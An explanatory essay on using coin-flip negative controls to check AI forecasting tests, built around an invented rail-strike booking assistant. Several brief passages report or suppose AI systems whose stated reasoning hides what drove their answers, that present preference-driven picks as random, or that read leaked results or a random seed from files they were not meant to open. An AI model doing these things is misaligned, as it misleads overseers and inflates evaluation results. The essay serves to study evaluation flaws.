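# What Chance-Level Scores on Coin-Flip Controls Show About Forecasting Skill

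## Testing for predictions a system does not state, and the coin-flip control

A forecasting test normally involves asking a person or computer system how likely an event is, then scoring the answer once the outcome is known. Language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, have become good at such tests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the best models are now statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

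An indirect test infers what a system was predicting from its behavior or internal activity, without asking it. As a safeguard, testers often include items whose outcomes are decided by a coin flip or some other fair draw. Nobody can forecast a fair draw, so a system that reliably scores well on those items must be getting its answers some other way. When a system scores well on real events but no better than chance on the coin flips, testers may conclude that it is forecasting.

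### Why look for a prediction that nobody asked for

The most obvious reason to test for unstated predictions is that software agents book travel, order stock and schedule work, mostly without anyone asking them for a probability. If an agent books around rail strikes before they happen, the people who depend on it have an interest in knowing that it does this and how.

A stated probability can also fail to reflect all the information a system has. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions carried information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out, though only a little for the strongest models. A system can also report something correctly and not act on it. *The belief-action gap in language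 model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, while navigating a small grid, correctly reported a wall in its path and chose that direction anyway.

A forecasting model's written reasoning does not always show what influenced its forecast. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a model news articles with each question, then removed the articles one at a time. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases, nearly a quarter, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have from one run to the next.

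### Reading a prediction from a choice, or from internal activity

A tester can infer a system's prediction without asking it to state a probability by offering it a choice that rewards it only if the event occurs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offered models bets that gain *r* points if the event occurs and lose one point if it does not. If a model acts as though the event has probability *p*, taking the bet gains it an average of *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) points, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). This threshold is 20% when *r* = 4 and 10% when *r* = 9, so a model that takes the bet at nine points and refuses it at four is behaving as if the probability were between 10% and 20%.

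The arithmetic assumes that only average winnings matter, which is reasonable for some systems but not for others. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the decision as a bet. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

The other method is to examine a system's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to extract information from these numbers without altering the model. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to estimate whether each of a model's forecasts would turn out right. The model was overconfident; when it stated a confidence of about 93%, its answers were right only 70% of the time. The probe's confidence levels were more accurate, differing from the true rates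 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the model's own. However, the probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Evidence from a system's behaviour and evidence from its internals both need interpretation. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gives the example of an agent that turns left at a junction. The agent may have compared two paths, repeated a stored response to a familiar sight, or followed a local rule, and an observer sees the same left turn in every case. Examining the model's internals does not remove the difficulty, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses when it chooses.

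### An assistant, 400 strikes and 400 draws

Consider an invented case, simple enough to carry the whole argument. An AI assistant books travel for someone who has to get to another city. On 400 occasions a rail strike is possible, and each time the assistant must book a seat before anyone knows whether the strike will go ahead. It can book the train, which runs only if there is no strike, or a replacement coach, which the rail company lays on only if there is one. A coach ticket therefore pays off only if the strike happens. A wrong booking strands the traveller either way, so the two mistakes cost the same, and an assistant that is trying to get its traveller there should book the coach whenever it puts the chance of a strike above one half. (This is the bet above with *r* = 1.)

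Nobody asks the assistant how likely the strike is, and it does not offer an estimate. Of the 400 strikes, 200 go ahead. The tester counts a booking as fitting the outcome if the service on the ticket ran.

The strikes are the real events in the test. Their outcomes depend on factors such as pay offers, union votes and the state of the talks, so they may be partly predictable. The tester also sets 400 random-outcome controls, or coin-flip controls. In each control, the assistant again chooses between a train and a coach and books without seeing the result, but a fair random draw, which no evidence about the world can predict, decides which service runs.

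| Test items | What decides which service runs | Bookings that fit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 real events | Whether the strike goes ahead | 272 | 68% |
| 400 random-outcome controls | A fair random draw | 202 | 50.5% |

### Accuracy, chance level and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of bookings that fit the outcome. On the real events it is 272 ÷ 400 = 0.68, or 68%.

Chance level is the score to expect when the answers are statistically independent of the outcomes, so that knowing what the assistant booked would not help in guessing which service ran. For a fair coin it is 50%, or 200 fitting bookings over 400 draws. Actual results scatter around this figure. Random guessing would produce between 190 and 210 fitting bookings about seven times in ten, so a result of 202 is unremarkable. It would practically never produce 272.

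The real events also have a chance level of 50%, but only because exactly half of the strikes went ahead. If 280 of the 400 had gone ahead, an assistant that ignored the news and always booked the coach would have matched 280 outcomes and beaten the assistant in the example. Testers who use real events with an uneven split need to require a correspondingly higher score.

Unlike accuracy, the Brier score takes into account how sure a forecaster was, so it needs a probability for each forecast. The score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives a strike an 80% chance of going ahead scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and the score for a set of forecasts is the average. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

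Accuracy is the natural measure for a test that records only choices. A Brier score requires probabilities, and a ticket doesn't show how close the decision was. If a tester treated every coach ticket as a forecast of 100% and every train ticket as a forecast of 0%, each of the 128 wrong bookings on the real events would add a full point, and the average would be 128 ÷ 400 = 0.32. That is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, even though the bookings were right far more often than chance.

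Published results for stated forecasts mostly use the Brier score or a version of it. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public comparison of human and AI forecasters, switched in March 2026 to a rescaled version called the Brier Index. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, a forecaster who always gave coin-flip odds would get 50% on this index, and one with perfect foresight would get 100%. Although these percentages look like accuracies, they are rescaled Brier scores, so the assistant's 68% can't be compared with them.

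### Cues and leaks

A high score on a test can come from something other than the ability the test is supposed to measure. For example, a pupil who has not revised for a multiple-choice exam may notice that the longest option tends to be right, and choose it. Forecasting tests can contain similar cues, which are features of a test item that correlate with its outcome and can raise the score without a forecast of the event.

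A cue usually works for a reason. In a multiple-choice exam, for example, the correct option may be longer than the others because the teacher added qualifications so that nobody could dispute it. The teacher's drafting habit is the cue channel, the route by which the cue (length) comes to correlate with the answer. In tests of AI systems, the cue channel can be the wording of the items, stored records or search results.

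Now suppose the pupil sees the marking sheet on the teacher's desk. This is a leak, a cue channel that carries information about the outcome itself before the answer is due. The booking assistant would have a leak if a search for the travel date returned a news story from the day after the strike.

### The same procedure without the active ingredient

The coin-flip control is modeled on the laboratory's negative control, in which researchers repeat the whole procedure without the active ingredient and check that the effect goes away. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them* that if the effect persists, something other than the ingredient must be producing it. Epidemiologists have developed this reasoning into a theory of their own.

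*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that can make them harder to kill with antibiotics. Some wells on a laboratory plate receive a candidate compound and others receive none. Biofilm should grow normally in the untreated wells. If it does not, something else on the plate is holding it back, so a lack of biofilm in a treated well is no longer evidence that the compound works.

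Negative controls sometimes fail. Hunter and colleagues also cite an experiment on brain stimulation and motor learning in which one group received no intervention and should have shown no change. Some people in that group changed significantly in how accurately they responded. Any similar change in the people who received stimulation therefore called for caution, since something other than stimulation could evidently cause it.

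A clean control has the opposite effect, and researchers may rely heavily on it when they have no other check. In *Enhancing African coelacanth monitoring using environmental DNA*, Oliver, Shum and colleagues (2024) tested 15 seawater samples from off South Africa for traces of the coelacanth, a rare fish that lives in deep underwater caves. They also analysed seven negative controls. For some, they filtered purified water on board the ship, next to the real samples, and for others they used sterile water in place of extracted DNA. They processed all the controls in the same way as the seawater.

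None of the controls showed contamination, and three of the 15 seawater samples contained coelacanth DNA. Two came from a cave where an underwater camera showed four of the fish. The third came from a slope five kilometres south of the canyon, where nobody had seen a coelacanth before and no camera was running. Oliver and colleagues relied on the clean controls to conclude that the DNA in that sample was really in the water. They left open how it got there. A coelacanth might have passed by recently, or the current might have carried the DNA down from the canyon.

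The coin-flip control in the booking test keeps the same assistant, the choice between two tickets and the scoring method, but the outcome depends on a fair draw, which nobody can predict. If the assistant had also scored 68% on the draws, something other than forecasting would have been at work, perhaps a leak or a scoring mistake. It scored 50.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the control showed no sign of such a problem.

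The two scores may not prove that the assistant forecasts strikes, though they appear to. The reasoning seems to be the same as for the third seawater sample. On that reasoning, the clean control means the effect on the real events is genuine, and the effect here is forecasting skill, which is accuracy on real events that comes from using evidence available beforehand.

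## Why every strategy scores at chance on a random outcome

The assistant's bookings matched 202 of the 400 coin-flip controls, about as many as guessing would produce. This score mostly reflects the coin flips rather than the assistant, because any way of choosing between two tickets has a 50% chance of being right when the draw is fair and unconnected to the choice.

### The proof

In a single control, the inputs are all the things that may shape the booking, including the assistant's training, the wording of the request, the search results and perhaps a random number inside the assistant's software. The draw is independent of the inputs if someone who knew all of them would still put the chance of the coach running at exactly one half.

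A given set of inputs leads to one particular booking. If that booking is the coach, it fits with probability 1/2, because the coach runs with probability 1/2. If it is the train, it fits with probability 1/2 for the same reason. Every possible set of inputs gives the same answer, so the average over all of them is also 1/2. In symbols, if the assistant books the coach a fraction *a* of the time, the expected share of fitting bookings is

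*a* × 1/2 + (1 − *a*) × 1/2 = 1/2,

and *a* drops out.

An assistant that books the coach all 400 times will therefore average 200 bookings that fit the draw. Another might book the coach only when the request contains the word "dispute". If that happens 120 times, it averages 60 fits from the coaches and 140 from the 280 trains, for a total of 200. An excellent forecaster of strikes also averages 200, because its knowledge of unions and pay offers doesn't help it predict the draw.

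The proof holds only if the draw is fair. If the coach runs with probability *q*, the expected share becomes *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*), which depends on *a* unless *q* = 0.5. With *q* = 0.55, an assistant that always books the coach scores 55% on average without skill or inside information.

The outcome must also be independent of any information that can reach the system. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict its landing better than chance. The problem is more practical for computer draws, because many random number generators compute their whole sequence from one starting number, the seed. An agent that found the seed in a file could work out every result in advance.

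### What a stated probability adds

Suppose the system also states a probability *p* that the coin will land heads. Half the time the coin lands heads and the Brier score is (1 − *p*)²; the other half it lands tails and the score is *p*². The average is

½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*² = *p*² − *p* + ½ = 0.25 + (*p* − 0.5)².

The second term is the cost of unwarranted confidence.

| Stated probability of heads | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier score |
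|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.26 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.34 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives the expected score as *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*, where *p* is the stated probability and *q* is the true one. Stating a probability that is off by ε adds ε² to the expected score, whatever *q* is. Hoessly is mainly concerned with patients, whose individual true risks nobody can observe. The tester does know *q* for a fair coin, so a single stated probability is enough to show how overconfident the system is.

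In *Bongard*, a technical report from the company AgentBull, Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) asked two models about a fair coin flip. Both models return probabilities for a list of options. Jev, a commercial model, gave heads a probability of 0.80, for an expected Brier score of 0.34. Bongard, the company's own model, gave 0.500, for an expected score of 0.25. Over many flips, both would call about half correctly.

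No forecaster can average below 0.25 on a fair coin, so a score of 0.25 on coin flips rules out overconfidence about coins. The system may have recognised that the draw was fair, or it may assign 50% to every question. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes a predictor that always assigns 50% as unskilled.

Smolin and Wilder's bets could reveal the same overconfidence in a system that states no probabilities. A bet that gains half a point on heads and loses one point on tails is worth taking only if the probability of heads is above 1/(0.5 + 1), or 67%. If a system is trying to maximise its points and takes this bet on a fair coin, its confidence in heads is unjustified.

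### What can push the score away from chance

If a system reliably beats 50% on the controls, the draw was unfair, the draw was not independent of the answers, or the scoring contained an error.

If some results leak to the assistant, its forecasts are no longer independent of the outcomes. If it learns the results of a fraction *s* of the draws and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. To reach 68%, it would need to know 36% of the results, or 144 of the 400. Guessing the other 256 would add 128 correct forecasts on average, for a total of 272.

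A faulty draw can be harder to spot. Suppose the tester makes sure that exactly 200 of the 400 draws go each way, and the assistant learns each result before the next booking. The assistant can then keep count and back whichever side has more draws left. This strategy averages about 212 fits, or 53%, even though no individual result has leaked.

Overly generous rules are one kind of scoring error. If the software allows three independent attempts at each booking and counts the item as a success if any attempt is correct, guessing succeeds 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5% of the time. The controls will show this inflation only if the same rule applies to them. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which deals with false positives in AI-assisted science, recommends running a negative control through the whole analysis, including any rules for selecting results. A tester who allowed retries on the strikes but not on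 the coin flips would see the expected 50% on the controls and an inflated score on the strikes.

Coin-flip controls cannot reveal some scoring errors. If the scorer swapped trains and coaches throughout, the assistant's 68% on the strikes would become 32%, but its expected score on the controls would still be 50%.

If an assistant scores above chance on a coin-flip control, something is wrong with the test. A score at chance doesn't distinguish a good forecaster of strikes from an assistant that knows nothing about strikes but has noticed a quirk in the wording of the requests.

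### Chance accuracy, a preference for heads and recognising a fair coin

A system that calls heads every time scores 50%, so the score doesn't show whether a system prefers heads or tails. It also doesn't show whether the system understands that the event is random. A system that knows the coin is fair may still call heads every time, because doing so doesn't lower its expected score. Measuring a preference requires counting the calls regardless of the results, and testing understanding requires asking the system about the odds.

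Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, counted the calls. They asked seven models to simulate a fair coin toss by answering "Heads" or "Tails", 50 times in each of four languages, and did not let them reason first. In English, GPT 5.1 answered heads 84% of the time and Grok 4 Fast only 34%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered almost exclusively tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but favoured heads in French. In Chinese, GPT 5.1 was nearly even, at 54% heads. (A fair coin tossed 50 times gives between 36% and 64% heads in about 97 runs out of 100, so the 54% is no sign of a preference, while the 84% clearly is.)

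Newer models still favor heads. When Ding and colleagues asked eight chat models the coin-flip question 40 times each, four of them, including Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max, said heads every time. People show a similar bias in earlier research that *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) uses as a baseline, where more than 80% of the coin-flip sequences they made up began with heads.

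These experiments asked the models to produce coin flips rather than predict them, so there was no accuracy to measure. If someone had tossed a fair coin alongside each answer, GPT 5.1's answers in English would have matched it half the time on average (0.84 × ½ + 0.16 × ½ = ½), and so would Claude Sonnet 4.6's long runs of tails.

A model can state the correct odds of a random event without giving answers that follow those odds. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat flip a coin ten times each, and all 20 answers were heads. Both models could describe the correct odds for such chance events in conversation. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found the same gap under tighter control in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%,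 and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%.

This matters for Brier scores because a tester can get a probability from a language model in two ways, by asking for one or by reading off the probability the model assigned to "heads" as its next word. Toney-Wails and Wails found that GPT-4.1's next-word probability was about 0.999 even when the prompt called the coin fair. In the formula above, 0.999 gives an expected Brier score of 0.499, close to the worst possible, whereas a stated 50% gives 0.25. The scores differ even though the model's estimate of the coin is the same in both cases, because the next-word probability measures how likely the model is to say "heads".

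A system's account of its choice doesn't reliably show its preferences either. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to break a tie at random between two leisure activities for a user. Many models more often picked the activity they had rated higher in a separate conversation, but mostly presented the pick as random.

A preference for heads doesn't reduce accuracy, but it can keep the control from detecting leaked results. If an assistant books the coach on every coin-flip control out of habit, its score is the share of draws in which the coach ran, even if the results are in plain view. A leak can raise the score only if it changes some of the answers, so testers should check how the predictions split between the two outcomes before treating a score of 50% as evidence that nothing leaked.

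### When the draw takes place and who can know the result

A result can leak only if the tester flips the coin before the assistant commits to an answer. Levy makes the corresponding point about ordinary forecasting tournaments, where organisers collect predictions before the events happen and so need not worry that anyone already knows the answer. Flipping the coin afterwards can still reveal a biased coin or a generous scoring rule, but it can't reveal a leak, because even an assistant with access to every file on the tester's computer would score 50%.

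To check the test software for leaks, a tester has to make the draws beforehand and store the results where the software keeps the outcomes of the real events. The assistant might then find the results in a folder it was not supposed to open, or infer them from the order of the items if the software had sorted them by result. An above-chance score would expose either problem. But nobody outside the test has seen the draws, so the assistant cannot remember them from training or find them through a web search.

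To check whether an assistant has had access to the results, the tester needs past draws that the press reported, such as a lottery or the coin toss before a televised match. No evidence from before the draw could have predicted the result, so an assistant that names the winners more often than chance was probably exposed to the reported results, either in training or during the test. Cutting off its web access would help to show which. Using draws from after its training data ended would also help, because it could get those results only from a search.

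| Draw | What an above-chance score can expose |
|---|---|
| Made after the answer | A faulty draw or a scoring error |
| Made beforehand and stored privately | These, and a leak in the test software |
| Made in the past and reported in the press | All of these, and a leak through the model's memory or a web search |

A model remembers a result better the more often it appeared in its training data. In an experiment described in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), researchers trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy saw the outcomes of certain forecasting questions. They randomly varied how many documents stated the outcome of each of 988 questions. Their estimate of the leakage was about zero when no documents stated the outcome, and it rose with every increase in the number of documents, reaching 0.063 at 64 per question. These were prediction-market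 questions, so the figure does not carry over to coin tosses. Still, the toss before a World Cup final would be a better test for memory leaks than a toss that a local paper mentioned once.

Published draws also need checking, because the two answers may not be equally likely. A lottery with balls numbered 1 to 49 has 25 odd numbers and 24 even ones, so a forecast of "odd" for the first ball is right 51% of the time. The toss before a match doesn't have this problem. If the coin is fair, the captain's call is right half the time whether it is heads or tails, by the same proof as for the assistant.

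### What a chance-level score certifies

A chance-level score on random-outcome controls shows that no leak, faulty draw or scoring error gave the system a detectable advantage over guessing on those items under that procedure. With more items, the test can detect smaller advantages.

The certificate covers the control items. It extends to the real events only where both kinds of item run through the same software, retry rules and scoring method. A shared channel is a route by which cues reach the system on both kinds of item. If the results of the draws and the outcomes of the strikes were in the same database before the assistant booked, and the assistant could read that database, then it was a shared channel and a leak. A leak big enough to produce 272 fitting bookings on the strikes should have produced about 272 on the controls, provided the assistant used it in the same way on both.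 The tester observed 202 on the controls, which is good evidence against such a leak.

That inference holds only if the results existed before the bookings, somewhere the leak could reach, and the assistant could have changed its bookings in response. It applies to leaks through the model's memory or web searches only if the draws were public. If the tester made all 400 draws after the assistant had booked, the score of 202 shows only that the draw and the scoring rules gave guesses no detectable advantage.

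## The step from a passed control to forecasting skill

The booking assistant's tickets fitted 68% of the strikes and 50.5% of the draws. Anyone who concludes from these two scores that it forecasts strikes is relying on three premises:

1. The assistant beats chance on the real events.
2. It scores at chance on the coin flips.
3. Anything other than forecasting that helped on the real events would also have helped on the coin flips.

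Therefore, the assistant forecasts strikes.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If the assistant beat chance on the strikes, something helped it. Anything other than forecasting should also have helped on the coin flips, and the score there shows no sign of help. A critic must therefore dispute a premise. The first two premises report measurements. The third is an assumption about how a test can go wrong, and neither score is evidence for it.

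### The two measured premises

Luck would almost never produce 272 fitting bookings if the strikes were 400 separate trials, but strikes that share a cause are not separate.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates the problem with a toy example. A hidden fair coin decides whether the probability of heads is 2/3 or 1/3 for all later flips. Anyone who has not seen the hidden coin should give each flip a 50% chance of heads, but two gamblers pick a side, one stating 2/3 every time and the other 1/3. The contest uses the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual result, so scores closer to zero are better. Stating 50% scores −0.693 per flip. The gambler who guessed the hidden coin correctly averages −0.637, and the other averages −0.868. Picking a side averages −0.752, which is worse than stating 50%, yet one of the two gamblers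 will nearly always win a long contest.

Strikes could behave the same way. Suppose all 400 came from just two disputes, with 200 in each, and that two-thirds of the strikes went ahead in one dispute and one-third in the other. An assistant that booked coaches throughout one dispute and trains throughout the other would match about 267 outcomes if it chose the right way round and about 133 if it chose the wrong way round. With no information about either dispute, it would have an even chance of scoring close to 272. A tester can guard against this by taking the strikes from many unrelated disputes. Suppose the tester did so, and that the first premise is true.

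The second premise is also true, at least to the precision that 400 draws allow. But it supports the conclusion only weakly, because every strategy has an expected score of 50% on a fair draw unconnected to the booking. Only a leak, a faulty draw or a scoring error could have moved the expected score away from 50%. The argument depends on the third premise alone to rule out anything else that might have raised the assistant's score on the strikes.

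### An assistant that follows detail

Suppose some messages asking the assistant to book name the union, the dates and the lines affected by a possible strike, while others say only that there may be a strike. Messages about strikes that went ahead more often include these details.

| | Detailed message | Brief message |
|---|---|---|
| Strike went ahead | 160 | 40 |
| Strike did not go ahead | 40 | 160 |

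Booking the coach after a detailed message and the train after a brief one would fit 320 of the 400 outcomes, or 80%. Now imagine an assistant that books this way 80% of the time and does the opposite the other 20%, whatever else the message contains. Detail points the right way for 320 strikes, and the assistant follows it on 256 of them. It points the wrong way for 80, and the assistant departs from it on 16. That makes 272 fitting bookings, the same score that looked like forecasting:

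0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

On the coin flips, detail fits the outcome only half the time, because the draw has nothing to do with the message. The expected score is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The assistant books in the same way on both sets of items. It follows the detail four times out of five, and this pays on the strikes and doesn't on the draws. More generally, if an assistant follows a cue a fraction *f* of the time and the cue fits the outcome a fraction *c* of the time, its expected accuracy is

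*fc* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*) = ½ + 2(*f* − ½)(*c* − ½).

When the draw is fair, *c* is ½, so the last term is zero however closely the assistant follows the cue. The third premise would hold only if *c* were the same on the strikes as on the draws.

It is hard to call this forecasting if the tester wrote the messages and the difference in detail came from the tester's writing habits. Travellers' own messages would not contain the difference, so the assistant would strand its users about half the time. (If detail reflected something about the dispute, such as a union that had already published its strike timetable, following it would be harder to dismiss.)

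Four assistants show what the control can and cannot tell apart.

| How the assistant books | Expected score on strikes | Expected score on coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs pay offers, votes and talks | 68% | 50% |
| Follows the detail of the message 80% of the time | 68% | 50% |
| Finds 36% of all results in a shared database and guesses the rest | 68% | 68% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |

The coin-flip control reveals when an assistant reads the database, but the forecaster and the cue-follower get the same score on it. A fair draw makes the outcome unrelated to the message, so neither the information a good forecaster would use nor an accidental cue helps predict it.

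So the third premise is wrong about cues in the messages, although it is roughly right about leaks and scoring errors that affect both kinds of item. A tester could fix the argument by replacing "anything other than forecasting" with "any leak or scoring error common to both", but the argument would then show only that no such leak or error produced the 68%.

### What a control has to share with the thing it checks

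The clean controls in Oliver and colleagues' coelacanth survey were more persuasive because they went through the same steps as the seawater, so stray DNA from the ship or the laboratory could have turned up in either. The coin-flip control offers the same protection against a leak in the test software, but not against a quirk in the strike messages, because that quirk cannot affect the draws.

In epidemiology, *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) sets two conditions for a negative control in studies that ask whether an exposure, such as air pollution, causes an outcome, such as death. The researcher replaces the exposure or the outcome with a stand-in and repeats the analysis. The stand-in must have no causal link to the variable that remains. It must also share the bias structure of the variable it replaces, so that whatever might create a false association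 in the main study could also create one in the control. Bots and colleagues explain that a variable that meets only the first condition is not a negative control under this definition.

Hunter and colleagues mention a control for the pollution study that uses the pollution level on the day after the deaths. Tomorrow's pollution cannot cause today's deaths, but a long spell of hot weather could raise both, along with today's pollution. An association between today's deaths and tomorrow's pollution would therefore be a warning that the weather may have distorted the study. If the researcher used tomorrow's lottery numbers instead, they would meet the first condition perfectly, because they have no effect on today's deaths either. But hot weather doesn't affect lottery numbers, so finding no association with them would not show whether the weather had distorted the study.

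The coin flip is like the lottery numbers with respect to cues in the messages. It is appealing because no evidence can predict it, so it meets the first condition better than almost any natural stand-in could. But the same property leaves it unconnected to the biases that the tester needs to check.

Researchers often skip the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only eight (4.3%) explained why the control should share the bias structure of the variable of interest, and 43.5% did not specify which type of bias they were trying to address. Part of the difficulty is that data cannot confirm the condition, so researchers have to argue for it from what they know about the subject. A control that misses one relevant common cause can show no bias even though the main result is biased.

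A control may fail to reveal a bias even if it shares that bias to some degree with the main study. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main study, and that opposing biases can cancel out and leave the control looking clean. In the booking test, suppose the tester wrote the control messages after making the draws and unwittingly included slightly more detail when the coach had won, so that the amount of detail fitted the result in 52% of the draws. The cue-follower would then average 51.2%, or about 205 fitting bookings, which nobody could distinguish from guessing. A stronger form of the same habit would be producing the 272 on the strikes.

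### Changing as little as possible

Social scientists call their version of the negative control a placebo test. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) surveys more than a hundred such tests and shows that one is informative only if it is more likely to fail when the main study has the suspected flaw than when it does not. Eggers and colleagues derive this condition from several assumptions. The two that matter most here are that the effect under study is absent from the placebo analysis and that, if the main analysis is biased, the placebo analysis is biased too, which they call a linked violation.

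Following cues in the messages doesn't make failing the coin-flip control more likely. Suppose the tester counts it as a failure when 220 or more of the 400 bookings match the draws. The cue-follower and the forecaster would each reach 220 by luck in about 2.6% of tests. Since both pass equally often, a pass should not change anyone's view of which one the tester has. In general, how far a pass should shift belief depends on the difference between the two pass rates.

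One of their examples is a study by Peisakhin and Rozenas of Russian television and the 2014 election in Ukraine. Places with a better signal for Russian news voted more heavily for pro-Russian parties, but they might have done so without the broadcasts. Peisakhin and Rozenas therefore repeated the analysis with the signal for Russian sports channels and found no such pattern. How strongly this supports an effect of the news broadcasts depends on how the broadcasters chose their transmitter sites. If they tended to put both news and sports transmitters near sympathetic areas, the sports analysis should have shown the same bias. If they favored sympathetic areas only for news, the sports analysis would show no pattern even though the news result was biased.

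Eggers and colleagues advise changing the main analysis as little as possible when turning it into a placebo test. The change has to remove the effect under study, but each further change risks also removing the flaw the test is meant to detect. Fowler and Hall's test of a claim about shark attacks is an example. Achen and Bartels had found that support for Woodrow Wilson fell more sharply in New Jersey's beach counties than in its other counties in 1916, after a series of shark attacks there, and they attributed the drop to the attacks. Fowler and Hall ran the same comparison of coastal and inland counties on 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks. They found a statistically significant difference in 27% of them, when the method should have produced one in about 5%, which showed that coastal and inland counties often diverge for other reasons. Eggers and colleagues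 point out that even this test assumes that the excess of false positives elsewhere also applied to New Jersey in 1916.

Other placebo tests look similar but check much less. Suppose every pupil who scores at least 60 in an exam gets a scholarship, and a researcher estimates its effect by comparing pupils just above 60 with pupils just below. The comparison would mislead if teachers had raised their favourite pupils' marks from 59 to 60. Researchers using this design often repeat the comparison at arbitrary marks, such as 45, where nothing changes and they expect no jump. But teachers have no reason to raise a mark from 44 to 45. Eggers and colleagues conclude that these fake cutoffs are uninformative about threats specific to the real one, though they can reveal a statistical method that finds jumps too readily. Coin flips have much the same value in the booking test, because they check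 the software and the scoring but lack the suspicious feature of the strikes.

A coin-flip control has to change how the outcome comes about, but it usually changes the content of the question as well. A question about a coin flip doesn't mention a union, pay offer or ballot, so the length and vocabulary of the message change too.

The cue-follower would still average 50% if the tester put the strike messages back and let a coin decide which service runs, because detail could not fit a fair draw more than half the time. Even in a control that looks like the real events, the process that made detail fit the strikes must also have a chance to make detail fit the draws. It would have that chance if, for example, the same person wrote both sets of messages in the same way after the results were in.

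When a control does carry the cue, the effect can be large. *ABCD* (2026) used a synthetic set of questions called NonsenseQA to measure how far language models rely on cues in the prompt. Some models inferred their answers from the answers to the example questions that came first. Median accuracies exceeded 95% under the standard test procedure. An alternative procedure, designed to resist such cues, lowered every model's median accuracy.

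### Checks that had nothing to detect

Researchers working on language datasets encountered this problem years before the current generation of models. In one popular task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers noticed that models could often find the answer from the hypothesis alone, so they began to check datasets with partial-input baselines, which are models that see only part of each item. If such a model did badly, they took this as a sign that the dataset was sound.

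Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to show why that inference fails. They added a code word to each premise and each hypothesis so that the two words together determined the answer.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Implies | Neither | Contradicts |
| Premise has C | Contradicts | Implies | Neither |
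| Premise has E | Neither | Contradicts | Implies |

Every row and every column contains each answer once, so one code word gives no information about the answer. If the pair of code words alone determines the answer, a model that sees only one of the two sentences cannot beat chance, and the dataset passes the check. A model that sees both sentences can still score 100% by memorising nine pairs of code words, without understanding either sentence.

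They then looked for the same thing in SNLI, a widely used dataset of this type. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With that extra word, the model solved about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong and that researchers would have classed as "hard". In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". The model correctly answered that the premise contradicted the hypothesis. By itself, the word gives almost no information about whether a boy is crying, but children in this dataset tend to smile at cameras.

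The 4.5-point gain is modest, and the model with the full text scored much higher, at 88.3%. Still, the gain shows that the problem in the artificial dataset also occurs in a real one. A passed check rules out only the cues it could detect, so examples that pass may still contain others.

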